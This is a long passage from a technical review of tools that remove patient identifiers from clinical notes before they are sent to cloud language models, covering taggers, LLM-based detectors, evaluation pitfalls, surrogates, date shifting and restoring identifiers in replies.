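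A tagger first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "Maria" might be one token, while the rarer "Lindqvist" might become "Lind" and "qvist". The model then uses the surrounding text to score every possible label for each token, which is how it can distinguish the surname in "Dr Graves" from the condition in "Graves disease". Its training data contained many surnames after "Dr" and many disease names before "disease", so the "name" label gets a high score in the first phrase and a low score in the second.

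The labels also have to show where an identifier starts and ends. Many taggers use five labels: Begin, Inside and End for the parts of a longer identifier, Single for an identifier of one token, and Outside for everything else. The correct labels for the tokens "Maria", "Lind" and "qvist" are Begin, Inside and End.

### Choosing the best legal sequence

Suppose that a tagger gives these invented scores to the three tokens:

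| Token | Outside | Begin | Inside | End | Single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Lind | **0.40** | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| qvist | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | **0.75** | 0.05 |

Taking the best label for each token separately gives Begin, Outside, End. A program that masked the name this way would send "[NAME] Lind[NAME]" to the provider, with half the surname still readable. The sequence is also invalid under the labelling scheme, because only Inside or End may follow Begin, and End may only follow Begin or Inside.

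The remedy is to score whole label sequences and allow only the legal ones. Of the 125 ways to label three tokens, 13 are legal. A sequence's score is the product of its labels' scores. The best legal sequence is Begin, Inside, End, which scores 0.60 × 0.35 × 0.75 ≈ 0.158. The second best, at 0.045, is Single, Begin, End, which treats "Maria" and "Lindqvist" as two separate names.

A program can compare 13 sequences one by one, but the number multiplies with every extra token. The Viterbi algorithm avoids this by moving through the text from left to right and keeping, for each label, only the best legal route that ends there:

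1. At "Maria", a route can start with Begin (0.60), Single (0.30) or Outside (0.05).
2. At "Lind", Inside can only follow Begin, which gives 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21. The best route to Begin comes from Single, at 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, and so does the best route to Outside, at 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12.
3. At "qvist", End can follow Inside, at 0.21 × 0.75 ≈ 0.158, or Begin, at 0.06 × 0.75 = 0.045. The program keeps the higher one. No route to another legal final label scores above 0.012.
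4. The program traces the winning route backwards and reads off End, Inside, Begin.

The computation now grows in proportion to the length of the text. But the search only repairs labels that contradict each other. If the model had given Outside a score of 0.9 for both halves of "Lindqvist", the best legal sequence would have masked "Maria" and left the surname visible.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

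OpenAI (2026) released a tagger called Privacy Filter in April, under a licence that lets anyone download, adapt and sell it. It is a general tool for finding personal information, not a medical one. It has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and can run on a laptop or in a web browser.

*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's engineers built the filter from a language model. They first trained a small model to predict the next token, as for a chatbot. They then replaced the part that predicts words with one that scores labels, and trained the model again on text with marked identifiers. They also changed it to use the text on both sides of each token, whereas a chatbot's model uses only the text before. Each of its eight layers draws on up to 128 tokens on either side. Each layer also contains 128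 small networks called experts but uses only four of them for any one token, so only 50 million of the model's parameters are active at a time. This makes the model fast for its size.

The model has eight categories of identifier. Each category has its own Begin, Inside, End and Single labels, and a single Outside label marks tokens that aren't part of any identifier, which makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 possible labels per token. A Viterbi search then finds the best valid sequence of labels.

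Users can adjust that search with six settings, which raise or lower the scores for moves such as entering an identifier or staying outside one. If the model gives "Manaus" 0.60 for Outside and 0.35 for Single, the city stays in the note by default. If the hospital doubles the weight on entering an identifier, Single rises to 0.70 and the filter removes the city. The same setting will also remove some harmless words elsewhere, so the filter gains recall but loses precision.

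The categories fit medical records poorly:

| Category | What it covers | Doubtful or missing in a medical note |
|---|---|---|
| Private person | Names and usernames of private people | Dr Graves, if a doctor at work counts as public |
| Private address | Specific locations associated with a private person | The hospital; the city Lindqvist visited |
| Private date | Dates of birth and other dates that identify a private person | Dates of visits, tests and symptoms |
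| Account number | Card, bank and other account numbers | Record, insurance and device numbers have no category of their own |
| Private phone, email and web address (three categories) | Contact details of private people | A ward's direct line |
| Secret | Passwords and access keys | Seldom relevant |

Privacy Filter does not follow Safe Harbor's list. It often keeps details that have no strong link to a person, and it has no category for ages over 89 or for employers.

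The model sometimes marks more than its definitions suggest. In the sample email from OpenAI's launch announcement, it masks the date of a product launch as a private date and a project file number as an account number. It might therefore catch Lindqvist's record number and the date of her visit, but a hospital would have to test the model on its own notes to find out. The hospital also can't simply instruct the model to follow Safe Harbor. To change what counts as an identifier, it has to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on notes marked according to the hospital's own rules.

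### What the maker's tests found

OpenAI's headline result is an F1 of 96% on PII-Masking-300k, a collection of artificial texts in six European languages, with 98% recall and 94% precision. These scores are per token. For complete identifiers with the correct start and end, F1 was 92.6%. OpenAI used rules to remove doubtful labels from the test data before calculating any of these scores.

A second, "corrected" F1 of 97.4% comes from rechecking only one kind of apparent error. De Bourcy and colleagues used a language model to review text that Privacy Filter had marked but that was not labelled in the test data, and the model classified about 10,000 of these marks as correct. They tried the same check on identifiers that Privacy Filter had missed, but dropped it because the model's judgments matched people's only 85% of the time. The correction therefore raised precision and left recall almost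 unchanged.

Another test is more relevant to clinical notes. The team wrote short English examples in which a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the identifier, after it or not at all. These are the recall figures:

| Type | Phrase before | Phrase after | No phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 86% | 71% | 58% |
| Names | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Account numbers | 100% | 92% | 80% |
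| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Dates | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |

Doctors write tersely and often leave such phrases out. The weak result for dates is the most worrying because dates are so common in medical notes. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because its examples without a phrase contained only the identifier, while a date in a real note has other text around it. The model card is also inconsistent. Its comparison of languages lists a recall of 96% for what appear to be the same 1,181 English examples with the phrase first, and between 71% and 82% for each of the 11 other languages.

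Untidy text lowers recall too. The model found 63% of identifiers after the team added odd spaces to them, like those that can appear when software extracts text from a scanned letter.

The test closest to medicine uses SPY, an artificial set of medical consultations and legal questions. Without extra training, Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.545, with a recall of 80% and a precision of 41%. Its F1 rose to 0.879 after training on 1% of the SPY training data, and to 0.962 after training on 10%.

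Some of that improvement came from learning labeling rules specific to the SPY data set. In SPY, only the details of the person asking the question are labeled as identifiers, so the untrained model lost precision whenever it marked somebody else's name. Training on SPY teaches the model to leave those names in, including relatives' names, which Safe Harbor requires removing. The test also left out dates, because SPY has no labels for them.

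An outside test of Privacy Filter without fine-tuning gave a similar result. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, measured an F1 of 0.464 on the medical half of SPY, compared with 0.273 for Presidio with its default settings. Uppala also trained another model, XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,592 of the medical examples, but its F1 was only 0.477. Differences in models and scoring may explain why OpenAI's result after training was so much higher, but no outside test has yet confirmed OpenAI's result.

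## Language models as detectors, alone and combined with other tools

A tagger's labels are set during training, so a hospital that wants different ones has to retrain it. A general language model takes its definition of an identifier from the prompt, the instructions that come with the text, so a hospital can add pager numbers or building names by writing another sentence. Hospitals can run the smaller models on their own machines. The largest run in the cloud, so using one means sending out text that still contains identifiers, which is a problem unless a contract covers the model.

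### Rewriting the note or listing the identifiers

The obvious method is to give the model the note and tell it to return the same text with placeholders in place of the identifiers. Lindqvist's note would then begin "[NAME], 47, MRN [ID], seen [DATE] at [HOSPITAL]". But the model generates all of this output token by token, including the medical text that should stay the same. It usually copies that text accurately, but the method doesn't guarantee it, and a reader can't tell whether a dose has been altered without checking the original.

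Small language models can make serious errors when they rewrite records to remove identifiers. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) had five language models rewrite hospital reports from Oxford. Google's Gemma 7B made up medical history ("historical factors include prior trauma-related injury sustained one month back"), translated text into other languages and recommended treatment. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini added comments on the task and long strings of punctuation until the prompt contained ten worked examples. The researchers saw no invented text from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but they read only 50 outputs for each model and prompt.

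Training helps language models remove identifiers. Dorémus (2025), in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, trained three local models to rewrite French emergency nurses' notes after getting no useful results from prompts alone. The best, Mistral 7B, reached an F1 of 0.967 on 3,000 notes. Dorémus used BLEU to check whether the models had damaged the text. BLEU is a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many runs of one to four words two texts share. It stayed above 0.986, but a score that high doesn't rule out a serious error. A model that changed "5 mg" to "50 mg" in the middle of a 200-word note and copied the rest perfectly would still score about 0.987.

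Dorémus trained Mistral 7B to output the single word "ANONYMOUS" when a note contained no identifiers, but the model also did so for 29 notes that contained some. A program that relied on this output would send those notes to the cloud model unaltered.

A safer method is to have the model list the identifiers and have ordinary code edit the note. For Lindqvist's note, the list might contain Maria Lindqvist, 4471902, 3 March 2026, St Brannoc's Hospital, Dr Graves, Manaus, 20 February and 27 February. The code searches the original note for each item and replaces every match with a placeholder, so none of the model's own sentences can reach the output. If the model invents a "Dr Hansen", the search finds nothing and the note stays as it was. The model can still cause medical text to be deleted by wrongly listing it as an identifier, but it can't change that text in any other way.

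Identifiers can still get through. The model may leave one off the list or write it differently from the note. If it lists "20 February 2026" where the note has only "20 February", the search fails and the date goes to the provider. A cautious program could hold back the note when a search fails. The search can also remove text that isn't an identifier. If the list includes the surname "Graves" alone, the search would also remove it from "Graves' disease", and a house number of 12 would remove every haemoglobin value of 12.

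In 2025, Wiest and colleagues used this method with eight local models on German clinical letters. Palacios and colleagues cite their result that about 99.2% of the identifying text was removed from 250 letters. Wiest's team measured this by counting characters. The task was easy because the models mostly had to find details at the top of a letter, such as the patient's name, date of birth, address and patient number. The team's definition of identifying text covers two of the eight identifiers that most tools would remove from Lindqvist's note.

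### Naming the hospital's own identifiers

Palacios and colleagues tested how much depends on the prompt. They ran eight large models in the cloud, under a business associate agreement, on the 100 children's cancer notes from Texas, in which three annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Each model rewrote the notes three times:

1. The first prompt listed the 18 HIPAA categories with examples.
2. The second added four kinds of identifier specific to the hospital: staff names next to their qualifications, pager numbers, the hospital's names and abbreviations, and the names of its buildings.
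3. The third kept all of this and warned against removing six kinds of harmless text, among them clock times, drug doses and test results.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best F1 with the first prompt. These are its averages over five runs:

| Prompt | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA categories | 95.8% | 88.1% |
| With hospital-specific categories | 97.5% | 80.7% |
| With warnings against over-redaction | 96.9% | 82.9% |

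With the second prompt, Sonnet found 48 of the 61 hospital-specific identifiers it had missed with the first. The change required no training or new software, just a few extra lines of text that anyone who knows the hospital could write. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the team wrote those lines after studying the errors on these same notes.

Other models responded differently. MiniMax M2.5 lost 14 points of recall with the second prompt. The precision of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B was 20% with the first prompt and 92% with the third. A hospital therefore can't assume that a prompt written for one model will suit another, or even the next version of the same model.

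TiDE, Stanford's own de-identification system, found only 76% of the identifiers in the cancer notes, although the team ran it without the list of patient details it normally uses. On 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, which contained little local shorthand, TiDE found almost 98% of the identifiers, more than any other system. The language models seem to have an advantage mostly on text that only insiders would recognise.

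### Errors in the answer key

Evaluators calculate recall and precision by comparing a program's marks with an answer key, the identifiers that people have marked in the same notes. Palacios and colleagues noticed that some of their models' false alarms looked like real identifiers. Across the 100 notes, the models had removed 414 apparent identifiers that weren't in the key. The team chose the ten notes with the largest disagreement, and an expert reviewed 49 of the supposed false alarms in context and judged them all to be real identifiers, such as abbreviations for the hospital and codes for its operating rooms.

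The team then marked those terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes, which raised the number of identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758. Sonnet's recall with the first prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, though its behaviour hadn't changed. Both percentages correspond to about 1,490 identifiers found, so it must have missed practically all of the 227 new ones, which the old key didn't count as misses. With the third prompt, its recall against the new key was 98.1%. The first prompt had the best F1 on the old key, but the third scored higher than the first on the new one.

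Identifiers that the annotators miss can distort the results of any published test. If the software misses them too, they aren't counted as misses, and the measured recall is too high. If the software finds them, they count as false alarms, and the measured precision is too low. A published recall of 99% therefore means that the software found 99% of the identifiers the annotators noticed.

It is hard to say how large the effect is elsewhere. The team picked the ten notes with the most disagreement, the 49 instances involved only 22 different terms, and it is debatable whether an operating-room code identifies a patient. Other answer keys look better. Kuo and colleagues had two clinicians mark every report, and a single clinician noticed 98.6% of the identifiers. All the two clinicians' disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked something. Dorémus used the models' output to recheck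 a key of 1,919 identifiers and added only nine. But this kind of check can't reveal an identifier that people and models both missed. When two tools differ by one point of recall, the error in the key may well be bigger than that difference.

### Several detectors at once

Detectors miss different identifiers, so a program can run several and remove whatever any of them marks. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the benefits and drawbacks of this approach.

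On a set of nurses' notes with 844 identifiers, a local language model alone missed 4.4% and a tagger trained on the i2b2 notes missed 13.0%. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed the same identifier 0.044 × 0.130 ≈ 0.6% of the time, which is about five identifiers. Together they missed 1.3%, or 11, so an identifier that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. That is still far fewer than the 37 that the language model missed alone, mostly because the combination caught more places. Precision fell from 88% for the language model alone to 57%, because the combination keeps the false marks of both tools.

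Burkin's toolkit, DeidSharp, combines patterns, that tagger and Google's Gemma 4 26B, a language model that runs on a workstation. The model reads the text in pieces of 2,000 characters that overlap by 200, so an identifier cut off at the end of one piece appears whole in the next. The model lists the identifiers it finds, and code ignores any that don't appear in the note. Further rules leave in place items that Safe Harbor allows, such as ages under 90 and bare years, as well as any number of three digits or fewer. If a detector fails, the toolkit returns nothing, because a partly cleaned note could be mistaken for a fully cleaned one.

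The toolkit can favour either kind of accuracy. The recall-first setting uses all three detectors, while the precision-first setting leaves out the tagger. Burkin adjusted the settings on some patients' notes and tested them on other patients' notes, and used three kinds of text in the final test:

| Text | Documents | Identifiers | Origin of the identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care nurses' notes | 1,307 | 889 | Realistic replacements for the originals |
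| Discharge summaries | 494 | 29,023 | Burkin's software filled blanks left by an earlier de-identification |
| Short clinical questions (ASQ-PHI) | 1,051 | 2,976 | GPT-4o invented the questions |

An identifier counted as found if a program marked any part of it. These are the results on the two sets of clinical notes:

| Tool | Nurses' notes: recall | Nurses' notes: precision | Summaries: recall | Summaries: precision |
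|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeidSharp, recall first | 98.9% | 54.3% | 95.3% | 95.9% |
| DeidSharp, precision first | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| DeidSharp without a language model | 88.3% | 43.0% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| deid, with local lists | 97.3% | 72.6% | 92.1% | 95.8% |
| Stanford/Penn tagger | 96.1% | 63.6% | 73.8% | 98.3% |
| Philter | 91.5% | 6.7% | 99.4% | 72.5% |
| GLiNER, a general tagger | 76.8% | 11.1% | 61.7% | 56.7% |
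| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% | 59.2% | 28.8% | 96.4% |

The recall-first setting had a precision of 54% on the nurses' notes. These contain less than one identifier each on average, so even a few false marks lower precision sharply. The setting made roughly 740 false marks in 1,307 notes and removed only 0.6% of the ordinary text. In the discharge summaries, which have about 59 identifiers each, it made more than two false marks per document and still had a precision of 96%.

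On the nurses' notes, the recall-first setting missed 10 identifiers and the precision-first setting missed 31. The recall-first setting made roughly 27 more false marks for each additional identifier it caught. That may be acceptable for a filter in front of a cloud model, depending on what the false marks remove.

Philter made about 14 false marks for every correct one in the nurses' notes, as one would expect from a program that deletes unfamiliar words when the notes are full of abbreviations. In the discharge summaries, it had the highest recall in the table, but the lenient scoring helped it a lot because it often marked only part of an identifier. Philter covered 83% of the identifying characters, compared with 97% for the recall-first setting.

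Privacy Filter missed about two-thirds of the identifiers in the nurses' notes and even more in the summaries. Its categories fit clinical notes poorly, and Burkin used OpenAI's version without further training. A hospital that installed it because of OpenAI's headline recall of 98% would send out most of the identifiers it meant to remove.

The Stanford/Penn tagger's low score on the discharge summaries, 74%, is largely due to how the blanks in them were filled. Burkin's software had to work out what kind of identifier each blank had once held, and where no rule fitted, it inserted a first name or surname. These fallback names made up 44% of all the identifiers. The tagger found 41% of them, and DeidSharp's recall-first setting found 89%. Both found more than 99% of the other identifiers, so DeidSharp's 21-point lead comes almost entirely from the fallback names. The nurses' notes make a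 fairer comparison, and there DeidSharp led Stanford/Penn by 2.8 points.

The old deid program still performed well on the nurses' notes, which its makers had used to develop it. The recall-first setting found 14 more identifiers than deid did when it used its local lists, but that difference could be due to chance.

Of the texts in the test, the short questions are most like what a doctor might type into a chatbot. The recall-first setting, the precision-first setting and the Stanford/Penn tagger each found 99.6% to 99.7% of the identifiers in them. Deid found 86% and Privacy Filter 70%. Real questions are probably harder, since a language model wrote these and Burkin consulted them throughout development.

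### What improved the results, and what harmed them

Burkin also published the designs that failed. In one, the language model checked its own list of identifiers. The program showed it the note again for each item and asked whether the item was an identifier, with instructions to keep it if in doubt. The model rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers, so recall fell from 96% to 71%, while precision rose by only three percentage points.

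The model worked much better as a check on another detector's marks. When it reviewed only what the tagger alone had marked, and could not reject places or organisations, precision rose by 12 points, though it wrongly rejected two identifiers. Without the limit on places and organisations, it rejected the names of real hospitals and wards.

Palacios and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried 14 arrangements in which models checked, corrected or outvoted one another. None had a better F1 than a single reading with the third prompt. They argue that the note already contains everything needed for the decision, so a second reading adds no information and gives the model a chance to undo correct decisions. That is consistent with the result of Burkin's self-check, and also with the successful check if that one helped because its two detectors had different weaknesses.

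With a short prompt, and with name lists and patterns alongside, recall rose with model size, from 89% for the smallest version of Gemma 4 that Burkin tested to 97% for the 26B version. Adding forty invented notes with example answers to the prompt raised precision from 77% to 84% but did not change recall. The census name lists that older tools rely on raised recall by less than half a percentage point and lowered precision by 20 points. Patterns did not measurably increase the number of identifiers found, but Burkin kept them because a pattern always gives the same result for the same text.

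On a workstation with a 16 GB graphics card, the language model took 0.4 seconds to process a nurse's note and 7.5 seconds to process a discharge summary. A doctor could reasonably wait that long for a single document. In the Texas study, the cloud version of Sonnet took about six seconds and cost just under one cent per neurology note.

Burkin acknowledges several limits to the comparison. Both sets of clinical notes come from one Boston hospital and contain replacement identifiers, which may be more regular than real ones. The other tools ran with their default settings, while DeidSharp's prompt included examples modeled on identifiers it had missed in similar notes. The Stanford/Penn tagger ran without the rules its makers combine it with, and none of the other tools used a language model. Burkin fixed the plan for the final run in advance, but only after seeing earlier results on the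 same notes.

Burkin is the study's only author and made the winning tool, and an AI assistant wrote the software and drafted the paper. The code is public, though, and the scoring program exactly reproduced deid's published results. The test left out one of the toolkit's detectors, which looks for details from the patient's own record, so a hospital that could use that detector should get somewhat better recall.

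### A cloud service and a small local model

Kuo and colleagues tested nine de-identification systems on 3,650 X-ray, scan and tissue reports and requests from Oxford's hospitals. Microsoft's cloud service came first, with an F1 of 0.939 (95.0% recall and 92.8% precision). AnonCAT, a British tool, reached 0.910 after extra training, and GPT-4 reached 0.898 with ten examples in its prompt. The team ran the tests between April and June 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current language models.

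Comparing each system's scores across types of report is more useful. GPT-4's F1 was 0.949 on general tissue reports, which follow a template, but 0.672 on X-ray reports from a bone and joint database. Those X-ray reports are free text and mention fractures named after people, which can be mistaken for identifiers, as Graves' disease can.

Training a detector on local reports can improve its recall for some identifiers and reduce it for others. After training on 365 local reports, AnonCAT had learned the formats of the hospital's internal extensions, and its recall for phone numbers rose from 24% to 99%. However, its recall for names fell from 98% to 79%.

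The study provides weak evidence on detecting patients' names, the identifier that matters most. Of the 6,901 names in the reports, 31 belonged to patients and the rest to staff, so a tool could have missed every patient's name and still scored almost as well.

A hospital that can't run a large model on every note can use one once to train a small model, as Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) did in *SHIELD*. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark the identifiers in about 13,000 Stanford notes, then used those notes to train a tagger with 184 million parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary workstation. On 1,381 other notes, the tagger had 88% recall and 89% precision.

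The small model had lower recall than its teacher, Gemini, on all nine kinds of identifier, averaging 81% against Gemini's 90%. It found only 55% of locations, and Gemini found only 66%. It was worse at finding hospital names in text from elsewhere, with recall falling from 79% at Stanford to 39% on the i2b2 notes. Training the small model still required sending the 13,000 notes to Gemini, so this approach doesn't avoid the cloud altogether.

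### Why the scores cannot be ranked together

It is tempting to line these figures up and pick the highest, but each team measured something different:

| Study | Text | What counted as an identifier | What counted as found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiest and colleagues | German clinical letters | Mostly the patient's details at the top of the letter | Each character separately |
| Palacios and colleagues | Children's cancer notes | HIPAA categories and hospital shorthand | The exact text no longer appears in the output |
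| Burkin | Nurses' notes, discharge summaries, short questions | Safe Harbor categories | A mark touches any part of the identifier |
| Kuo and colleagues | X-ray, scan and tissue reports | HIPAA categories, hospital names and staff details | Each word separately |
| Posada and colleagues | Many kinds of Stanford note | Nine categories, including ages | Marks cover at least 80% of the identifier |

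The scoring method, shown in the last column, can change a result substantially. Posada and colleagues scored the same Gemini output in two ways, and its recall for locations was 66% by whole identifier and 90% by token. When only part of an address is marked, the first method can count the whole address as a miss, while the second still counts the marked tokens as found.

The type of text affects the results just as much. Philter found 99.5% of identifying words at 78% precision in its makers' own test in San Francisco. In Burkin's test, it had 91.5% recall and 6.7% precision on nurses' notes, but 99.4% recall and 72.5% precision on discharge summaries. So the 99.2% from the German letters and the 98.9% from the Boston nurses' notes don't show which method is better, or even that the two are about equal.

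Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, because every tool is tested on the same notes and scored the same way against the same answer key. Even these results may not hold at another hospital, so a hospital has to test a tool on a sample of its own notes, with an answer key that includes its own shorthand. The sample needs to be fairly large. If a tool misses none of 300 identifiers, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below about 1%, and less confident if the identifiers come from a handful of similar notes.

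## What is put in an identifier's place, and how the answer is restored

A filter has to replace each identifier it finds. The choice of replacement affects what the cloud model can work out from the note, what a stranger could learn from the provider's copy, and whether the program can put Maria Lindqvist's identifiers back into the reply.

### Five versions of the same sentence

Lindqvist's doctor wrote: "Returned from Manaus, Brazil, on 20 February. Fever since 27 February." A filter could send any of these versions instead:

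| Replacement | What the provider receives | What the model can still work out | What an onlooker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Returned from ____, Brazil, on ____. Fever since ____. | A trip to Brazil and a fever | That something stood in each gap |
| Typed placeholder | Returned from [CITY], Brazil, on [DATE]. Fever since [DATE]. | The same, and what kind of detail is missing | The kind of detail in each gap |
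| Numbered placeholder | Returned from [CITY_1], Brazil, on [DATE_2]. Fever since [DATE_3]. | Also which mentions belong together, but not the time between dates | How many people, places and dates the note mentions |
| More general value | Returned from Brazil in 2026. Fever since 2026. | A true but vaguer history | The same vaguer history |
| Surrogate | Returned from Porto Alegre, Brazil, on 10 January. Fever since 17 January. | A complete history, partly false | A note that looks untouched |

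Blanks and typed placeholders are the easiest to produce, but they don't distinguish one person from another. *RedactOR* (Singh, Dzialo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes identifiers from Oracle Health's records before engineers and researchers use them. In the paper's sample record, the typed version replaces the names of the patient, his doctor and his wife with [PERSON]. A reader can tell who is who from the grammar, but a program restoring a reply has no way to determine which of the three names to put back. A filter that has to restore the answer therefore needs at least numbered placeholders.

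Generalisation replaces an identifier with a broader value that is still true. Shortening "Manaus, Brazil" to "Brazil" loses the information about malaria risk that "the Brazilian Amazon" would keep, but a program needs a table of regions or a local model to produce "the Brazilian Amazon". The program can't reliably turn a general value back into the original, though it seldom needs to, because the doctor knows which trip the reply refers to.

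The program SurrogateShield (Jathanna, 2026) changes only part of some addresses. If someone asks which pharmacies are open near a street address, it changes the house number by two to eight and sends the real street name. It does not use this lighter treatment when the message mentions HIV, abortion or certain other sensitive topics. Safe Harbor would require removing the street in every case.

A surrogate is a realistic false value. Surrogates produce the most natural text, but they can mislead the model. For example, if the patient's real city has a malaria risk and the surrogate is Porto Alegre, in the far south of Brazil where malaria is not a realistic worry, the model could wrongly discount malaria. Nothing in the text would show that the city is false, whereas a placeholder such as [CITY_1] shows that the city is missing, so the model's reply can request it.

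The main measurement in favour of surrogates doesn't capture this problem. Jathanna measured how closely 1,123 altered questions resembled the originals using BERTScore, which compares a language model's numerical representations of two texts. Questions with surrogates scored 94.85%, and those with Presidio's typed placeholders scored 81.59%. The test compared questions, not answers, so a false city could raise the score just by being a city name. Presidio also marks every date, while SurrogateShield looks for birth dates, so part of the gap comes from how much each program removed.

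### Shifting dates

If a filter replaced each date with a random one, it would destroy the intervals between them. Date shifting avoids this by moving every date in a patient's record by the same number of days. Here the filter moves them back 41 days:

| Event | Real date | Shifted date |
|---|---|---|
| Return from Brazil | 20 February 2026 | 10 January 2026 |
| Start of fever | 27 February 2026 | 17 January 2026 |
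| Hospital visit | 3 March 2026 | 21 January 2026 |

The fever still begins seven days after the return, and the visit still comes four days after that, but the season may change. TIDE 2.0, a Stanford program that prepares notes for research, moves each patient's dates by between 3 and 180 days in either direction (Posada, Datta and Desai, *TIDE 2.0*, 2026). Moving Lindqvist's dates back 180 days would put the start of the fever on 31 August, when influenza is much less likely in the United States than in late February.

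*Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) tested two ways of replacing dates, using a small Llama model and 97 documents that contained two dates each. Encrypting each date separately preserved their order in only 54% of documents, and the model never computed a correct further date. Shifting both dates by the same amount preserved their order in every document, and the model computed the further date correctly 98% of the time. However, it correctly judged whether an event was past or future only 5% of the time, compared with 73% for unaltered dates, because the event dates had been shifted but today's date had not. Giving the model a shifted date for "today" raised the figure to 77%.

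Lindqvist's doctor would have the same problem. A model given the real date, 3 March, would treat a visit dated 21 January as six weeks old. The filter could give today's date as 21 January instead, but the provider knows when the request arrived, so anyone there could subtract one date from the other, get 41 days and undo every date in the note. Elmahallawy and colleagues report that this method conceals dates as well as an ordinary shift, but they measured only how far the dates had moved. Even if the filter leaves out today's date, doctors often ask about patients on the day they see them, so the latest date in the note is a good clue to the shift. Date shifting therefore protects old records better than it protects a question about a patient who is on the ward now.

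### The linking table

A filter has to store its linking table, the private list of real values, somewhere safe. SurrogateShield keeps a separate encrypted table for each conversation on the user's device. It derives each table's key from a secret stored on the device, so a thief with the key to one conversation can't open the others. Jathanna lists a lost device among the threats this covers. But the secret is in a file on the same disk, so this protection seems to require encrypting the disk too.

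The program also has to keep two versions of the conversation, because a chat program usually resends the earlier messages with each new question. If those messages included the restored reply, Lindqvist's name would reach the provider with the doctor's second question. SurrogateShield shows the user the version with real values and sends the provider only the version with surrogates.

RedactOR stores original identifiers and their replacements in a shared index, so later documents can reuse the replacements. This keeps a patient's false name the same across records, but the index becomes a list of real people that the organisation must protect.

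Keyed pseudonyms make it possible to keep replacements consistent without storing a table. TIDE 2.0 chooses a false surname for Lindqvist as follows:

1. It combines "Lindqvist" with a secret key and runs the result through a hash function, which produces a very large number.
2. It divides that number by the length of a fixed list of false names and takes the remainder. The list had 2,276 entries in the published test.
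3. It uses the name at that position in the list.

The same name and key always give the same replacement, so Lindqvist has the same false surname in all her notes. TIDE 2.0 uses format-preserving encryption for record numbers, which turns each number into another of the same length. In the team's example, 15851368 becomes 15068153.

The key can decrypt a record number, but it can't recover a name, because many real names map to the same entry in the list. This works for TIDE 2.0 because nobody needs to restore a research copy. A chatbot filter must restore the identifiers in the answer, so Veil-Then-Reveal uses the key to reverse complete dates and most numbers, and keeps a table for names, places, organisations and email addresses, which it erases when the session ends. A filter that still has the original note could also rebuild the table by applying the key to the real names again.

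Keyed pseudonyms are secure only while the key stays secret. Posada and colleagues point out that anyone who obtains the key can compute the pseudonym for any name and search for it in notes already released. Changing the key protects only later releases. FF3, the encryption method TIDE 2.0 uses, has known weaknesses, and the current draft of the US standard has dropped it.

The new key may not change the date shift either. In the team's worked example, the false name and record number change, but 15 March 2023 becomes 25 March under both keys. With 356 possible shifts, the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 356. The team's test of new keys covered only names and record numbers. If the shift stays the same, someone could use matching dates to link two releases that are supposed to be unlinkable.

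### Restoring the reply

With numbered placeholders, restoring the reply is a simple search and replace, unless the model doesn't copy a label exactly.

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, had two small local models write summaries and letters from 190 invented British documents, including discharge summaries. The models altered 65 placeholders across 760 answers, for instance by changing their brackets or spacing, and Beskorovainyi's program restored them all. One placeholder was scored as a failure, but this was a scoring error. Russian was harder because names change their endings with the grammar, and with the weaker model the program correctly restored only 94.6% of name placeholders. A name counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the restored text, so the scoring would have missed a name put back in the wrong place.

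The two models also wrote 106 placeholders that the program had never issued. Most of the saved examples were [ORG_2] in replies to Russian certificates, where the model referred to an organisation that the document didn't name. No program can restore these, because the table has no entry for them.

Beskorovainyi's program tolerates altered placeholders. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a stricter program that restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in the table and passes further local checks, and leaves anything else unchanged. The stricter rule is safer when a placeholder is ambiguous, because showing a doctor the wrong patient's name is dangerous, while a leftover [NAME_1] is only a nuisance.

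Surrogates are harder to restore because models shorten names. SurrogateShield first searches the reply for each complete surrogate, then for parts of any surrogate it hasn't found, and finally for approximate matches. It doesn't search for parts of a name it has already restored, because searching for "Ashley" after restoring "Ashley Wise" might also change "Ashley County". Under that rule, if a reply used "Ashley Wise" and later "Ms Wise", the false surname would remain in "Ms Wise".

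Jathanna reports no unrestored surrogates in 1,124 queries. It isn't clear how demanding that test was, because the paper says the timing run on the same queries was done offline, without calls to a language model. An unrestored surrogate would also be harder to notice than a leftover placeholder, because a stray "Ms Wise" in Lindqvist's chart looks like another patient.

Some values never need restoring because the model's reply doesn't repeat them. In tests of Veil-Then-Reveal with three small models, the replies repeated between 42% and 80% of the surrogates, and the program restored all of these. Dates that the model calculates need a different method, because they aren't in any table of surrogates. If the program moved the patient's dates back 41 days and the model suggests a review on 24 January, the program has to add 41 days and show 6 March, but it must leave the publication date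 of a guideline unchanged.

### One person, one replacement

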